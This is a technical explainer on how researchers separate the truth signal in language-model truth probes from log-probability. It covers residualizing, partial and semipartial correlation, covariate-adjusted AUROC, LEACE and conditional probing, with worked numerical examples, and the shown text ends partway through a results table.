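# Removing log-probability from truth probe scores: methods, evidence and pitfalls

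## Why truth probe scores and log-probability go together

A truth probe is a classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to score how true a statement is. Researchers train probes on statements whose truth they already know, hoping the probes will then detect falsehoods that the model's visible output does not reveal. But true statements are often also the ones to which the model assigns high probability, so a probe that learned only to distinguish likely from unlikely text could still sort many collections of true and false statements almost perfectly.

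Researchers can control for log-probability in several ways. They can predict the probe score from log-probability by regression and keep only the remainder, or compare true and false statements with roughly equal log-probability. They can also write statements whose false versions are more likely than the true ones, or measure how much the probe improves a classifier that already uses log-probability. Researchers disagree about which control to use, and some doubt that removing log-probability is a good idea. To follow the disagreement, readers need some definitions and need to know why probe scores and log-probability move together.

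### Probes and their scores

Take the statement "The city of Paris is in France." A language model splits it into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and represents each token as a long vector of numbers, the activation, which changes from layer to layer. For truth probing, researchers usually take the activation at the last token, often the full stop, because by that point the model has processed the whole statement. Call this vector $x$. A linear probe consists of one weight vector $\theta$ of the same length, and the probe score is the projection of the activation onto it:

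$$s = \theta \cdot x$$

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) computes $\theta$ in about the simplest way, by subtracting the mean activation of the false statements from that of the true ones: $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. Logistic regression, the more common method, finds the weights that best predict the labels. Either way, each statement gets a numerical score with no threshold, and "Paris is in France" should score higher than "Paris is in Japan".

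Researchers usually evaluate truth probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can compute it for anything that ranks statements, including log-probability, and compare the result directly with the probe's AUROC.

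### Log-probability and perplexity

A language model gives every token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a statement with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the log-probability is the sum

$$\log p(w) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Each term is zero or negative, and a total closer to zero means the text is more likely. Longer statements have more negative terms, so many researchers divide by the number of tokens, $n$, to get the mean per token. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative mean, $\exp(-\tfrac{1}{n}\log p(w))$, and is lower for more likely text. Other researchers use only the term for the final token, or only the terms for the answer (here, the name of the country) given everything before it.

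These versions can disagree. In an invented example where each word and the full stop count as one token, a model gives the five tokens of "Gaborone is in Botswana." log-probabilities of −12.0, −1.0, −2.0, −0.5 and −0.5. It gives the seven tokens of "Paris is in the Czech Republic." log-probabilities of −7.0, −1.5, −2.0, −1.0, −5.7, −0.1 and −0.2.

| Version | Gaborone (true) | Paris (false) | Likelier statement |
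|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | −16.0 | −17.5 | the true one |
| Mean per token | −3.2 | −2.5 | the false one |
| Perplexity | 24.5 | 12.2 | the false one |
| Final token | −0.5 | −0.2 | the false one |
| Answer only | −0.5 | −6.8 | the true one |

The mean favours the false statement because it averages "Czech", the only really surprising word about location, with six other tokens. The final token is a full stop, which has almost nothing to do with geography. Dropping the full stop would help little, since "Republic" is nearly certain after "Czech". Even the sum ranks the statements correctly partly by luck. If the rare name Gaborone had scored −14.0, the true statement would have totalled −18.0 and ranked below the false one. Only the answer-only version isolates the part that makes the statement true or false. So "we controlled for log-probability" means little unless the researcher specifies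 which version they used.

The choice between negative log-likelihood and perplexity may matter less on short, uniform statements than this example suggests. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) used likelihood alone as a truth score on true and false statements about six topics, averaging over 12 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. In English, negative log-likelihood reached an AUROC of .7250 and perplexity .7235. The gap was wider in Thai, where negative log-likelihood reached .5598 and perplexity .5843.

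### Why true statements tend to be likelier

One reason is that most training text is right about most things. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough figure from a corpus of news articles with factuality labels. Among the event mentions that annotators labelled with certainty, about 2% were labelled "false". This is only a proxy, since the label concerns whether an event happened, and an article can correctly report that it did not.

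Sheer frequency is only part of it, because errors also scatter. Ravfogel and colleagues work with a toy world in which each subject has one correct attribute. With probability $\rho$ the text gives the correct attribute, and otherwise it gives one drawn at random from a set $A$. A model that cannot tell which kind of text it is reading should then assign

$$P(\text{correct}) = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{|A|}, \qquad P(\text{any one wrong attribute}) = \frac{1-\rho}{|A|}$$

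With $\rho = 0.5$ and 100 attributes, half of the text is random noise, but the correct attribute still has probability .505, compared with .005 for each wrong one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives birthdays as an everyday example, since each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones. The paper also shows how to turn any base model into a classifier of valid and invalid text, by calling a string valid when its probability exceeds one divided by the number of plausible errors. That classifier fails on facts the model could not have learned, such as birthdays absent from its training text, so the link between probability and truth should be weak for such facts.

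Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a random error. His 86-million-parameter model gave a higher probability to the correct solution than to the wrong one from the corpus in 87.4% of pairs. When he instead added up the probability of every wrong solution the error generator could have produced, the correct one held only 59.0% of the total, compared with the 50% expected from a model that copied training frequencies. Most of the apparent preference for truth therefore came from scattering, with wrong solutions splitting their probability among themselves. This matters for probing because the standard datasets also pair one true version of a statement with one false version.

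The way researchers write the false versions adds to the effect. For their statements about cities, Marks and Tegmark replaced the right country with another, drawn in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements. For their Spanish vocabulary statements, they substituted a random English word from the dataset, which gave sentences like "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (the right word is "chair"). A random word is more unexpected than a wrong country, which is at least the right kind of word for the sentence. A model can therefore assign the random word a low probability with hardly any notion of truth.

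Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, also strengthens the link between truth and log-probability. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train assistants to be honest, which makes the model assign higher probability to true answers than to false ones.

### Where the relation reverses

Adding "not" reverses most of this pattern. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most likely country is still France, because the two names appear together so often in text, but that completion is now false. The true completions, such as Japan, Peru and Botswana, split the remaining probability, so each gets only a small share, as each false completion does when the sentence has no "not".

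Marks and Tegmark measured both situations. They correlated the truth of each statement with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B, a large open model of the time, assigned to it:

| Dataset | Correlation of truth with log-probability |
|---|---|
| City and country | .85 |
| Spanish–English translation | .95 |
| City and country, negated | −.63 |
| Spanish–English translation, negated | −.89 |

These correlations are very strong. With equal numbers of true and false statements, and log-probability normally distributed with the same spread in each group, a correlation of .85 would mean that log-probability alone separates true from false with an AUROC of about .99. A probe score that was related to truth only through log-probability, and correlated with log-probability at .9, would correlate with truth at .9 × .95, or about .86, on the translation statements and at .9 × −.89, or about −.80,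 on their negations. Someone who tested it only on the affirmative statements would mistake it for an excellent truth probe.

A truth probe's score could plausibly reflect log-probability, because the model computes its next-token probabilities from the same hidden states that the probe reads. Marks and Tegmark also saw signs of a closely related feature. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the city statements and their negations separate along opposite directions, as they would if the model represented how closely a city and a country are associated. The two directions align only in later layers. When they trained probes on likely and unlikely text with no factual content, the probes did well on the translation statements but worse than chance on some datasets where true statements are not reliably more probable than false ones.

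Researchers still use the four datasets, but now usually pool them. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a single truth direction for Qwen3-32B, fitted on the city and translation statements and their negations. Its AUROC is 1.0 within the affirmative statements and within the negated ones. A direction that followed likelihood alone would have ranked false statements above true ones in one of those two groups.

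Popular misconceptions can reverse the relation even in sentences without "not". Many people repeat a misconception in much the same words, so it is not scattered across many different versions. Krestnikov tested a controlled analogue in which the errors followed one consistent false rule and each problem had a single wrong solution. The largest of the original models gave the correct solution 48.8% of the probability, which is no preference for the truth. He attributes the small shortfall below 50% to length, because the false solutions were slightly shorter and shorter strings have higher summed probability. One other single-rule error he tried was less likely than the truth, so consistency does not always remove the preference. Still, when a consistent falsehood is more common in the training text than its correction, we should expect the model to assign it a higher probability. Post-training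 partly corrects this, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces both common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

### How stable the relation is across tasks and models

Short statements about capitals and vocabulary are an extreme case. Under the same normality assumption as before, Srey and colleagues' English AUROC of about .725 would correspond to a correlation of only about .39. On Hindi translations of the same statements, likelihood alone gave an AUROC of about .55. The models' command of the two languages differs, and so does the influence of word frequency and surface form on the probabilities.

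The broadest recent measurements use answers that models wrote themselves. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) generated answers to six benchmarks with base and post-trained models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families, using eight methods of choosing tokens. They compared each answer's log-probability given the prompt, an answer-only measure, with whether the answer was correct. For each model and benchmark, they sorted the answers by log-probability into ten equal-sized bins and correlated the bins' average log-probability with their accuracy. Averaging removes most of the scatter between individual answers, so these correlations are high and not directly comparable with Marks and Tegmark's.

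The relation depended more on the benchmark than on the method of choosing tokens. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, it was strongly positive, and close to a straight line for Qwen3-8B-Base. For the same model it was weaker but still positive on the science, medicine, general knowledge and programming benchmarks. It was negative on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer. Zenn and Geiping suggest that base models may have been trained on too little instruction-following text, or may not distinguish likely completions that follow the instructions from likely ones that break them. Post-trained models showed a small positive relation on IFEval and mostly positive relations on the other benchmarks, while base models varied much more.

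Higher accuracy also went with a stronger link between log-probability and correctness across benchmarks, models and methods (r = .66 for base models and .59 for post-trained ones). This fits the argument from Kalai and colleagues that where a model has not learned the answers, its probabilities have little to do with which answers are correct. On this evidence, truth and log-probability should be more confounded in more accurate models.

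When Zenn and Geiping sampled 32 answers to a single prompt and correlated log-probability with correctness among them, the correlations centred on zero, and MATH500 was the only benchmark with a positive average. Much of the relation across a dataset may therefore come from differences in difficulty between questions, since easy questions get answers that are both more likely and more often correct. A probe tested on a mix of easy and hard questions could score higher by picking up on difficulty, even if it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

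Log-probability can be a near-perfect, weak or misleading stand-in for truth, depending on the statements and the model. A high AUROC alone does not show what the probe has picked up. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that many existing probes strongly track properties that merely accompany truth in their training data, including response likelihood. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) lists as a limitation that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood. The controls are meant to test whether a given probe's score carries any information about truth that log-probability does not.

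## The case for regressing log-probability out of the score

Suppose a researcher has trained a truth probe and used it to score a few thousand labelled statements. The easiest way to check whether the scores reflect more than likelihood is to predict each score from the statement's log-probability, subtract the prediction, and see whether the remainder still separates true from false. Statisticians call this residualizing. The only extra work is a very small regression, because the same pass that produces the activations also gives the log-probabilities.

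Residualizing also works on existing datasets. Matching true and false statements on log-probability requires writing new statements or discarding many of the old ones, especially when the two groups barely overlap. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of matching men and women on physical strength, which discards many of the strongest and weakest people and leaves a narrower range to learn from. Marks and Tegmark's city statements would have the same problem, since truth and log-probability correlate at .85 there.

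Dropping data to remove a confound can also inflate the result. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted people's gender from brain scans while controlling for brain size. They dropped participants until gender and brain size no longer correlated significantly, which removed 46% of the 217 participants from the grey-matter data and 40% from the white-matter data. Prediction often improved, though it should have got worse with less data and without brain size as a clue. The dropped participants tended to be those the classifier got wrong or barely got right. In a simulated dataset chosen to show the effect clearly, the classifier mislabelled 75% of the dropped cases and 20% of the rest.

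Finally, residualizing gives one number on a familiar scale, the AUROC of the residualized score, which researchers can compare with the original AUROC across layers, models and datasets. However, this number is easy to misread and depends on some choices in the procedure.

### The procedure

1. Train the probe on one set of statements and fix its direction.
2. Score a second set of statements that played no part in the training. Record each statement's log-probability $L_i$ and its number of tokens $n_i$.
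3. Split the second set into folds, keeping the true and false versions of a statement together. For each fold, use all the other folds to fit the least-squares regression
$$s_i = a + bL_i + cn_i + e_i$$
4. Use the fitted coefficients to predict the scores in the fold left out, and subtract the predictions:
$$\tilde{s}_i = s_i - (\hat{a} + \hat{b}L_i + \hat{c}n_i)$$
5. Compute the AUROC of the residualized scores $\tilde{s}_i$.
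6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on many bootstrap samples, which are new datasets of the same size drawn with replacement from the second set. The middle 95% of the resulting AUROCs gives a confidence interval.

For example, suppose score and log-probability are measured in standard deviations from their means, length is left out of the regression, and the slope is .70. A statement whose log-probability is one standard deviation above average then has a predicted score of .70. If its actual score is 1.20, its residualized score is .50. A statement with the same log-probability and a score of .40 has a residualized score of −.30, although its raw score is above average.

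The scores in step 2 need to come from statements the probe wasn't trained on. A probe with thousands of weights separates its training statements too cleanly, so a slope fitted to their scores could be wrong for other statements.

The regression includes length because summed log-probability depends on it, and the probe score may also depend on it for other reasons. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) uses a log-likelihood ratio summed over the tokens of an answer, so the size of its score also depends on length. Regressing length out changed the AUROC for single answers by at most .01 in every comparison but one, where it fell from .88 to .81.

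The regression can include categories as well as numbers. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tests whether well-separated activations predict how easily a model can be steered by adding a vector to them. It controls for the dataset with one indicator variable per dataset, which amounts to subtracting each dataset's average. A truth-probe researcher could do the same for topics or even single questions. A separate intercept for each question would remove the differences in difficulty that Zenn and Geiping's results suggest.

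Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, followed most of this procedure. He took directions that separate right from wrong answers in one domain, such as mathematics, and used them to score models' answers in another, such as questions about films. At each layer he regressed the scores on each answer's mean log-probability per token and token count, then computed AUROCs from the residuals, and his main finding still held.

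Lu also refitted the regressions in every bootstrap sample. The slope is an estimate that varies with the sample of statements, so fitting it once and then resampling the residuals leaves out a source of error and usually makes the interval too narrow. Lu resampled whole questions, since answers to the same question are not independent. A bootstrap sample contains some questions more than once, and if the regressions are fitted in folds, all copies of a question have to go into the same fold.

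### Why the regression needs separate folds

Fitting one regression to the whole dataset is simpler, but it can push a classifier's performance below chance. Many brain-decoding researchers have used this method, regressing the confound out of every voxel (a small cube of the scan) before splitting the data and training a classifier on what remains. When Snoek and colleagues did this to control for brain size while predicting gender, the classifier did significantly worse than chance in all of their white-matter analyses and some of their grey-matter ones, whereas controlling for brain size should at worst reduce performance to chance.

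To see what went wrong, suppose the confound correlates perfectly with the label. Once the confound has been regressed out of every feature over the whole dataset, each feature is uncorrelated with the confound, and therefore with the label. A feature that happens to correlate positively with the label in the training set must then correlate negatively with it in the test set. The classifier learns the positive relation and gets the test cases wrong. In a simulation with 1,000 features of pure noise and a perfect confound, Snoek and colleagues got an accuracy of 0%.

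Weaker confounds also cause this bias, which grows with the number of features and with the correlation between confound and label. Random features always correlate slightly with the label by chance, and whole-dataset regression makes these correlations smaller than chance would. When Snoek and colleagues instead fitted the regression on the training part of each fold and applied it to the test part, the noise features gave chance accuracy at every confound strength. Accuracy on the brain scans was lower than without any control but still above chance.

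This bias may already have misled people. Todd and colleagues (2013) could no longer decode which rule a person was following after they controlled for reaction time in this way. Snoek and colleagues suspect that the control was partly responsible, because a later study by Woolgar and colleagues adjusted for reaction time differently and could decode the rules from much of the brain. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* also compared the two ways of fitting on brain scans, with brain size and age as confounds. Fitting within folds gave estimates closer to the performance on entirely new data.

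How much this bias affects truth probes depends on the order of the steps, because it arises only when a classifier learns from the residuals. In the procedure above, the probe's direction is fixed before the regression, so no classifier can learn the wrong sign. A worthless probe would average about .5 even if the researcher fitted the regression to all the scores at once. Lu fitted his regressions on the answers he was evaluating, but his directions came from another domain, so Snoek and colleagues' objection matters little there. It applies fully when someone residualizes the activations first and then trains a probe on them. Using folds adds almost no work, so it is a sensible default in both cases.

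### Partial and semipartial correlation

Write $s$ for the probe score, $t$ for truth (1 or 0) and $L$ for log-probability. The partial correlation is the correlation between score and truth after regressing log-probability out of both:

$$r_{st \cdot L} = \frac{r_{st} - r_{sL}\,r_{tL}}{\sqrt{1 - r_{sL}^2}\,\sqrt{1 - r_{tL}^2}}$$

The semipartial correlation leaves truth as it is and regresses log-probability out of the score only:

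$$r_{t(s \cdot L)} = \frac{r_{st} - r_{sL}\,r_{tL}}{\sqrt{1 - r_{sL}^2}}$$

The numerator is the same in both. It is the observed correlation minus the correlation we would expect if score and truth were related only through log-probability.

Suppose the score correlates with truth at .80, log-probability correlates with truth at .60, and the score correlates with log-probability at .70. The numerator is .80 − .70 × .60 = .38. Dividing by $\sqrt{1 - .49} = .714$ gives a semipartial correlation of about .53. Dividing again by $\sqrt{1 - .36} = .80$ gives a partial correlation of about .67. The partial correlation is always at least as large in absolute value as the semipartial, because the extra divisor is at most 1.

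The partial and semipartial correlations are easier to interpret when squared. Log-probability alone explains 36% of the variance in truth, and adding the score raises this to about 64%. The squared semipartial correlation is this gain of 28 percentage points. The squared partial correlation is the same gain divided by the 64% of the variance that log-probability alone does not explain, which gives 44%.

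The AUROC of a residualized score behaves like the semipartial correlation, because residualizing the score removes log-probability from the score but not from the labels. The labels have to stay "true" and "false", because an AUROC needs two groups and residualized labels would no longer form them. With equal groups and normally distributed scores, as before, a correlation of .53 corresponds to an AUROC of about .81, and the raw score's correlation of .80 corresponds to .97. A paper that reports a partial correlation of .67 and another that reports a residualized AUROC of .81 could therefore be describing the same probe on the same data.

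Researchers can also compute the reverse partial correlation, holding truth fixed to check whether the score still correlates with the confound. *The First Token Knows* (2026) did this for a confidence score and answer length, since wrong answers tend to be both longer and less confident. Regressing correctness out of both variables shrank their correlation from −.16 to −.02 for a Llama model on PopQA, a set of factual questions. On TriviaQA, about −.18 remained. In our example, the correlation between score and log-probability with truth held constant is (.70 − .80 × .60) / (.60 × .80), or about .46. So this probe's score partly tracks log-probability even among statements that are all true or all false, but it also carries information about truth beyond log-probability.

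Residualizing the score on log-probability is a way of carrying out a multiple regression in steps. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, if we regress truth on score and log-probability together by least squares, the coefficient on the score is the same as if we first residualize the score on log-probability and then regress truth on the residual alone. Residualizing truth as well does not change the coefficient. In the example, with truth, score and log-probability in standard deviations, both methods give .38/.51, or about .75. Residualizing therefore makes the same assumptions as multiple regression, including a straight-line relation. The theorem holds exactly only for least squares on a single dataset, so fitting in folds or using logistic regression gives slightly different numbers.

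Residualizing can also raise the correlation between score and truth. If log-probability is unrelated to truth but still affects the score, it adds noise, which can be the main reason a probe looks mediocre. This could happen when a researcher pools affirmative and negated statements, because truth correlates with log-probability in opposite directions in the two groups and the correlations can cancel. If the score correlates .50 with truth and .70 with log-probability, and log-probability correlates 0 with truth, the semipartial correlation between truth and the residualized score is .50/.714, or .70.

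### Other ways to adjust the same score

A researcher can convert the scores and log-probabilities to ranks and compute the partial correlation from those, which allows for a curved relation as long as it always goes in the same direction. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used this method to test whether pairs of models with more different outputs make fewer of the same mistakes. After controlling for differences in meaning and for the models' ability, they found a rank correlation of −.216, with a 95% interval from −.309 to −.122. They ranked the values before residualizing. An AUROC on residuals ranks them afterward, so a few extreme log-probabilities can still distort the slope. Truth labels have only two values, which limits the rank correlation a probe can reach. When half the statements are true,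 even a probe that ranks every true statement above every false one reaches only about .87.

Logistic regression of truth on both variables is a natural choice for a yes-or-no outcome. Under the same normality assumption, one standard deviation of the probe score in our example adds about 4.2 to the log-odds that a statement is true, and one standard deviation of log-probability adds about 0.4. Each coefficient is adjusted for the other variable, but the accuracy of the whole regression is not adjusted for log-probability, as Snoek and colleagues point out about adding confounds to a classifier's inputs. Adding log-probability can only raise accuracy on the data used for fitting, and high accuracy could come entirely from log-probability.

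Janes and Pepe (2006) make the same point with a simulated medical test in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*. The test separates sick from healthy people by half a standard deviation, and a covariate such as age separates them by one and a half. Together, the test and the covariate classify people well, but under their assumptions the test's AUROC among people with the same covariate value is only about .60.

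Janes and Pepe propose estimating that last quantity directly. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. Their covariate-adjusted version sets a separate threshold for each value of the covariate, so that the false-positive rate is the same at every value. They illustrate it with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Older men tend to have higher PSA levels and are also more likely to have cancer, so an unadjusted curve includes some accuracy that comes from age alone. For a truth probe, the area under the curve adjusted for log-probability is the probability that a true statement scores higher than a false statement with the same log-probability.

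*Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) describes how to compute the covariate-adjusted area under the ROC curve. To apply the method to truth probes, a researcher regresses the score on log-probability using only the false statements. For each true statement, she then finds the percentile its score would have among false statements with the same log-probability. The adjusted area is the average of these percentiles.

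In the example, fitting the regression on only the false statements lowers the slope of score on log-probability from .70 to about .34. The slope across all statements is steeper because true statements have both higher scores and higher log-probabilities, so it includes part of the gap between true and false. Subtracting the steeper line therefore removes some of the separation that the researcher wanted to measure. At a fixed log-probability, true statements outscore false ones by 1.19 standard deviations of the raw score, but after ordinary residualizing the average gap is .76. In general, ordinary residualizing multiplies the gap by $1 - r_{tL}^2$, which is .64 here.

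The table shows the whole example, again with equal numbers of true and false statements and normal distributions with the same spreads and correlations in both groups.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| AUROC of raw score | .97 |
| AUROC of log-probability alone | .86 |
| AUROC of logistic regression on both | .97 |
| Partial correlation | .67 |
| Semipartial correlation | .53 |
| AUROC of score residualized over all statements | .81 |
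| Covariate-adjusted AUROC, fitted on false statements | .94 |

The .81 and the .94 are both "the AUROC after controlling for log-probability", computed from the same data. The .94 is closer to what most people would take that phrase to mean, since it measures how well the score separates equally likely true and false statements. It also depends more on the data. If few false statements are as likely as the typical true one, the researcher has to extend the line to where she has hardly any false statements to check it against. The .81 is the more cautious figure when more likely statements are more often true and also score higher. Reporting both would let readers see how much the choice matters.

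Researchers who match on a covariate still need to adjust for it. Janes and Pepe report that when researchers select healthy people to match the sick ones on that covariate, the unadjusted curve comes out too low. Snoek and colleagues found the opposite bias when they dropped participants, which suggests that the effect of matching depends a good deal on how researchers do it.

### Adjusting the score or the activations

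The methods described so far adjust a single number per statement. A researcher can instead regress log-probability, or another confound, out of every dimension of the activation and then train a probe on the residuals. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, did this for prompt length. He gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 444 programming tasks and recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. A linear probe on that activation predicted whether the code would pass its tests with an AUROC of .881. Prompt length could have explained this result, since harder tasks may have longer prompts.

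Di Cicco split the data at random 50 times. For each split, he fitted a regression on prompt length for each of the activation's 2,560 dimensions in the training part, subtracted the predictions from both parts, and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe reached .842. A model using only prompt length reached .657, and none of three more flexible versions did better.

Prompt length clearly does not explain most of the probe's success. Di Cicco also requires the residualized probe to score above .657, which is stricter than necessary, because a probe that tracked only length would score about .5 once length was removed. The probe in our worked example would fail by his standard, since it scores .81 after residualizing and log-probability alone scores .86, even though the probe adds a lot to what log-probability explains.

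For a linear probe whose direction is already fixed, adjusting the score and adjusting the activations give identical results. The score is a weighted sum of the activation dimensions, so its slope on log-probability is the same weighted sum of their slopes. The methods differ only when the researcher trains a new probe on the adjusted activations, as Di Cicco did. The new probe can use a direction that the original did not use, so its AUROC shows whether the activations contain a usable signal apart from the confound, but not whether the original probe was using one.

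Linear erasure is a third method. The best-known version is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues published in 2023. It changes the activations as little as possible, in mean squared distance, while making every dimension uncorrelated with the chosen variable. For a single variable such as log-probability, the two adjustments look very similar. Let $c$ be the vector of covariances between the activation's dimensions and $L$, and let $\hat{L}$ be the best linear prediction of $L$ from the activation. Then

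$$x_{\text{resid}} = x - c\,\frac{L - \bar{L}}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}, \qquad x_{\text{LEACE}} = x - c\,\frac{\hat{L} - \bar{L}}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{L})}$$

Residualizing uses the actual log-probability of each statement, whereas LEACE uses only the information about log-probability in the activation. Once fitted, LEACE therefore works on new activations whose log-probabilities are unknown, and researchers can even apply it inside a running model. But it completely deletes one direction of the activation, including anything else the model represents along that direction. If truth lies partly along it, LEACE removes that part of truth too. An old probe whose direction overlaps with the deleted one also loses part of its signal, so reusing it after LEACE will not in general give the same scores as residualizing.

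In *Controlling for effects of confounding variables on machine learning predictions*, Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2020) argue for adjusting a model's predictions instead of its inputs. Regressing a confound out of each input separately is the most common control in brain imaging, but they showed on real and simulated data that it can produce false positives, because a model can learn information about the confound that the regressions did not remove. Adjusting the predictions gave correct results in those cases. It also let them divide a model's performance into a part that the confound explains and a part independent of it.

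A linear probe is less exposed to this problem than a neural network would be, because every residualized dimension, and any weighted sum of them, has zero correlation with log-probability on the data used for the regressions. But zero correlation still allows a curved relation. A dimension could be high for both very likely and very unlikely statements, and a straight-line fit would remove nothing from it. Inspecting all 2,560 dimensions for curves is impractical, whereas a researcher can easily plot a single probe score against log-probability and fit a curve if the points bend. Even a well-chosen curve removes only what the measured log-probability captures. Anything the probe has picked up can affect the result only through the score, so it is easier to look for it there.

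## The case for asking what the probe adds to a log-probability baseline

Residualizing removes log-probability from the probe score. Other researchers instead predict truth as well as they can from log-probability alone, then add the probe score and measure how much the prediction improves. This improvement is called the incremental gain. In the worked example above, adding the probe score raises the AUROC from .856 to .971, a gain of about .12.

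The argument for this measure is mostly practical. Anyone who runs a model can get log-probabilities with almost no extra effort, whereas a probe needs labelled statements, a choice of layer and access to the model's hidden states. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) argues that researchers should compare any monitor that reads hidden states with the most easily obtained signal that might explain its success. If the probe only repeats what log-probability provides, a high AUROC does not make it worth using.

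### Beating log-probability and adding to it

Papers often treat three results as interchangeable:

- The probe has a higher AUROC than log-probability.
- A model that uses both predicts truth better than a model that uses only log-probability.
- The score and truth are still related among statements with the same log-probability, which is what a partial correlation measures.

The table shows why they differ, using four invented probes and the worked example's assumptions. Log-probability correlates with truth at .60 in all four cases, so its AUROC is .86.

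| Probe | Correlation with truth | Correlation with log-probability | AUROC alone | AUROC with log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copy of log-probability | .54 | .90 | .82 | .86 |
| Weak probe with unrelated errors | .50 | .30 | .79 | .91 |
| Measure of word rarity | 0 | −.50 | .50 | .91 |
| Probe from the worked example | .80 | .70 | .97 | .97 |

Adding the weak probe to log-probability raises AUROC by .05, while adding the noisy copy doesn't raise it at all. Someone who compared only their separate AUROCs would still choose the noisy copy, because it scores higher alone.

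A probe that tracked only word rarity could not tell true statements from false ones, but it could still improve on a log-probability baseline. Rare names such as Gaborone lower a statement's log-probability whether or not the statement is true, and a combined model could use the probe's score to correct for this. The score's partial correlation with truth, controlling for log-probability, would be .43. So a gain over the baseline shows that a score is useful alongside log-probability, but not that it measures truth. A gain can also be spurious if the baseline is too simple. Researchers can check for this with permutation tests that hold log-probability fixed.

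With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, adding a score to log-probability would never worsen the prediction, and would improve it if the score is related to truth at a fixed log-probability. Adding any probe that beats log-probability would also improve it, because the combined model could ignore log-probability. With real data, a combined model can do worse than its own baseline, because thousands of noisy inputs can easily worsen a fitted model's predictions. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), a detector that used 33 features of the model's output had AUROCs of .770 to .833. Adding hidden states with 16,384 dimensions lowered them to between .748 and .793.

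### Conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, gave the distinction between beating and adding a formal statement. Let $B$ be the baseline, $\phi(X)$ the model's representation of the text $X$, and Perf the performance of a trained probe on new data. Researchers had usually reported what the paper calls baselined performance:

$$\text{Perf}(\phi(X)) - \text{Perf}(B)$$

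Conditional probing instead trains one probe on the baseline and the representation together, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the representation:

$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi(X)]) - \text{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

Their main example is predicting a word's part of speech. Most words have one usual part of speech, so the word alone is a good predictor. A representation that encoded only the exceptions would predict worse than the word alone, so the baselined difference would be negative even though the representation contains exactly the information the word lacks. In RoBERTa, an older language model, the baselined difference suggested that information about part of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information supplied by the word itself fades, while the rest lasts into much deeper layers.

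When Perf is the negative of the log loss, the conditional difference estimates a quantity from information theory:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\phi(X) \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, \phi(X))$$

Here $Y$ is the label, $\mathcal{V}$ is a family of predictors such as linear classifiers, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest average log loss that any member of the family can reach. The restriction to a family matters because the model computes its activations from the text. If the baseline were the full text, the activations would add no ordinary mutual information with the label. But a linear classifier given only the letters of "Gaborone is in Botswana" cannot determine that the sentence is true, while one given the model's activations may be able to do so easily.

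For a truth probe, $B$ is log-probability. The researcher can add either the whole activation or the single score of a probe whose direction is already fixed. Adding the activation tests whether the layer contains anything useful beyond log-probability, whereas adding the score tests whether this particular probe delivers it. With AUROC as the measure of performance, the incremental gain of a score $s$ over log-probability $L$ is

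$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}(L, s) - \text{AUROC}(L)$$

### A small gain over a strong baseline

Li, Ma and Wang (2026) designed the experiment in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* around this difference. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its identifier in a public catalogue. An answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that does not exist. In the other task, the model answered multiple-choice questions.

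Their baseline is much broader than log-probability. It has five parts: the identity of the answer, surface features such as length, the answer's text, the prompt, and a group of confidence signals that includes token log-probabilities, entropy and the agreement between repeated samples. They fitted a logistic regression to each part and another to the five resulting scores. To this combined model they added the score of a probe on the hidden states as a single extra column, so that the thousands of hidden-state dimensions could not overwhelm the baseline.

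| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | .9889 | .9438 | .9905 | .0016 (.0006 to .0028) |
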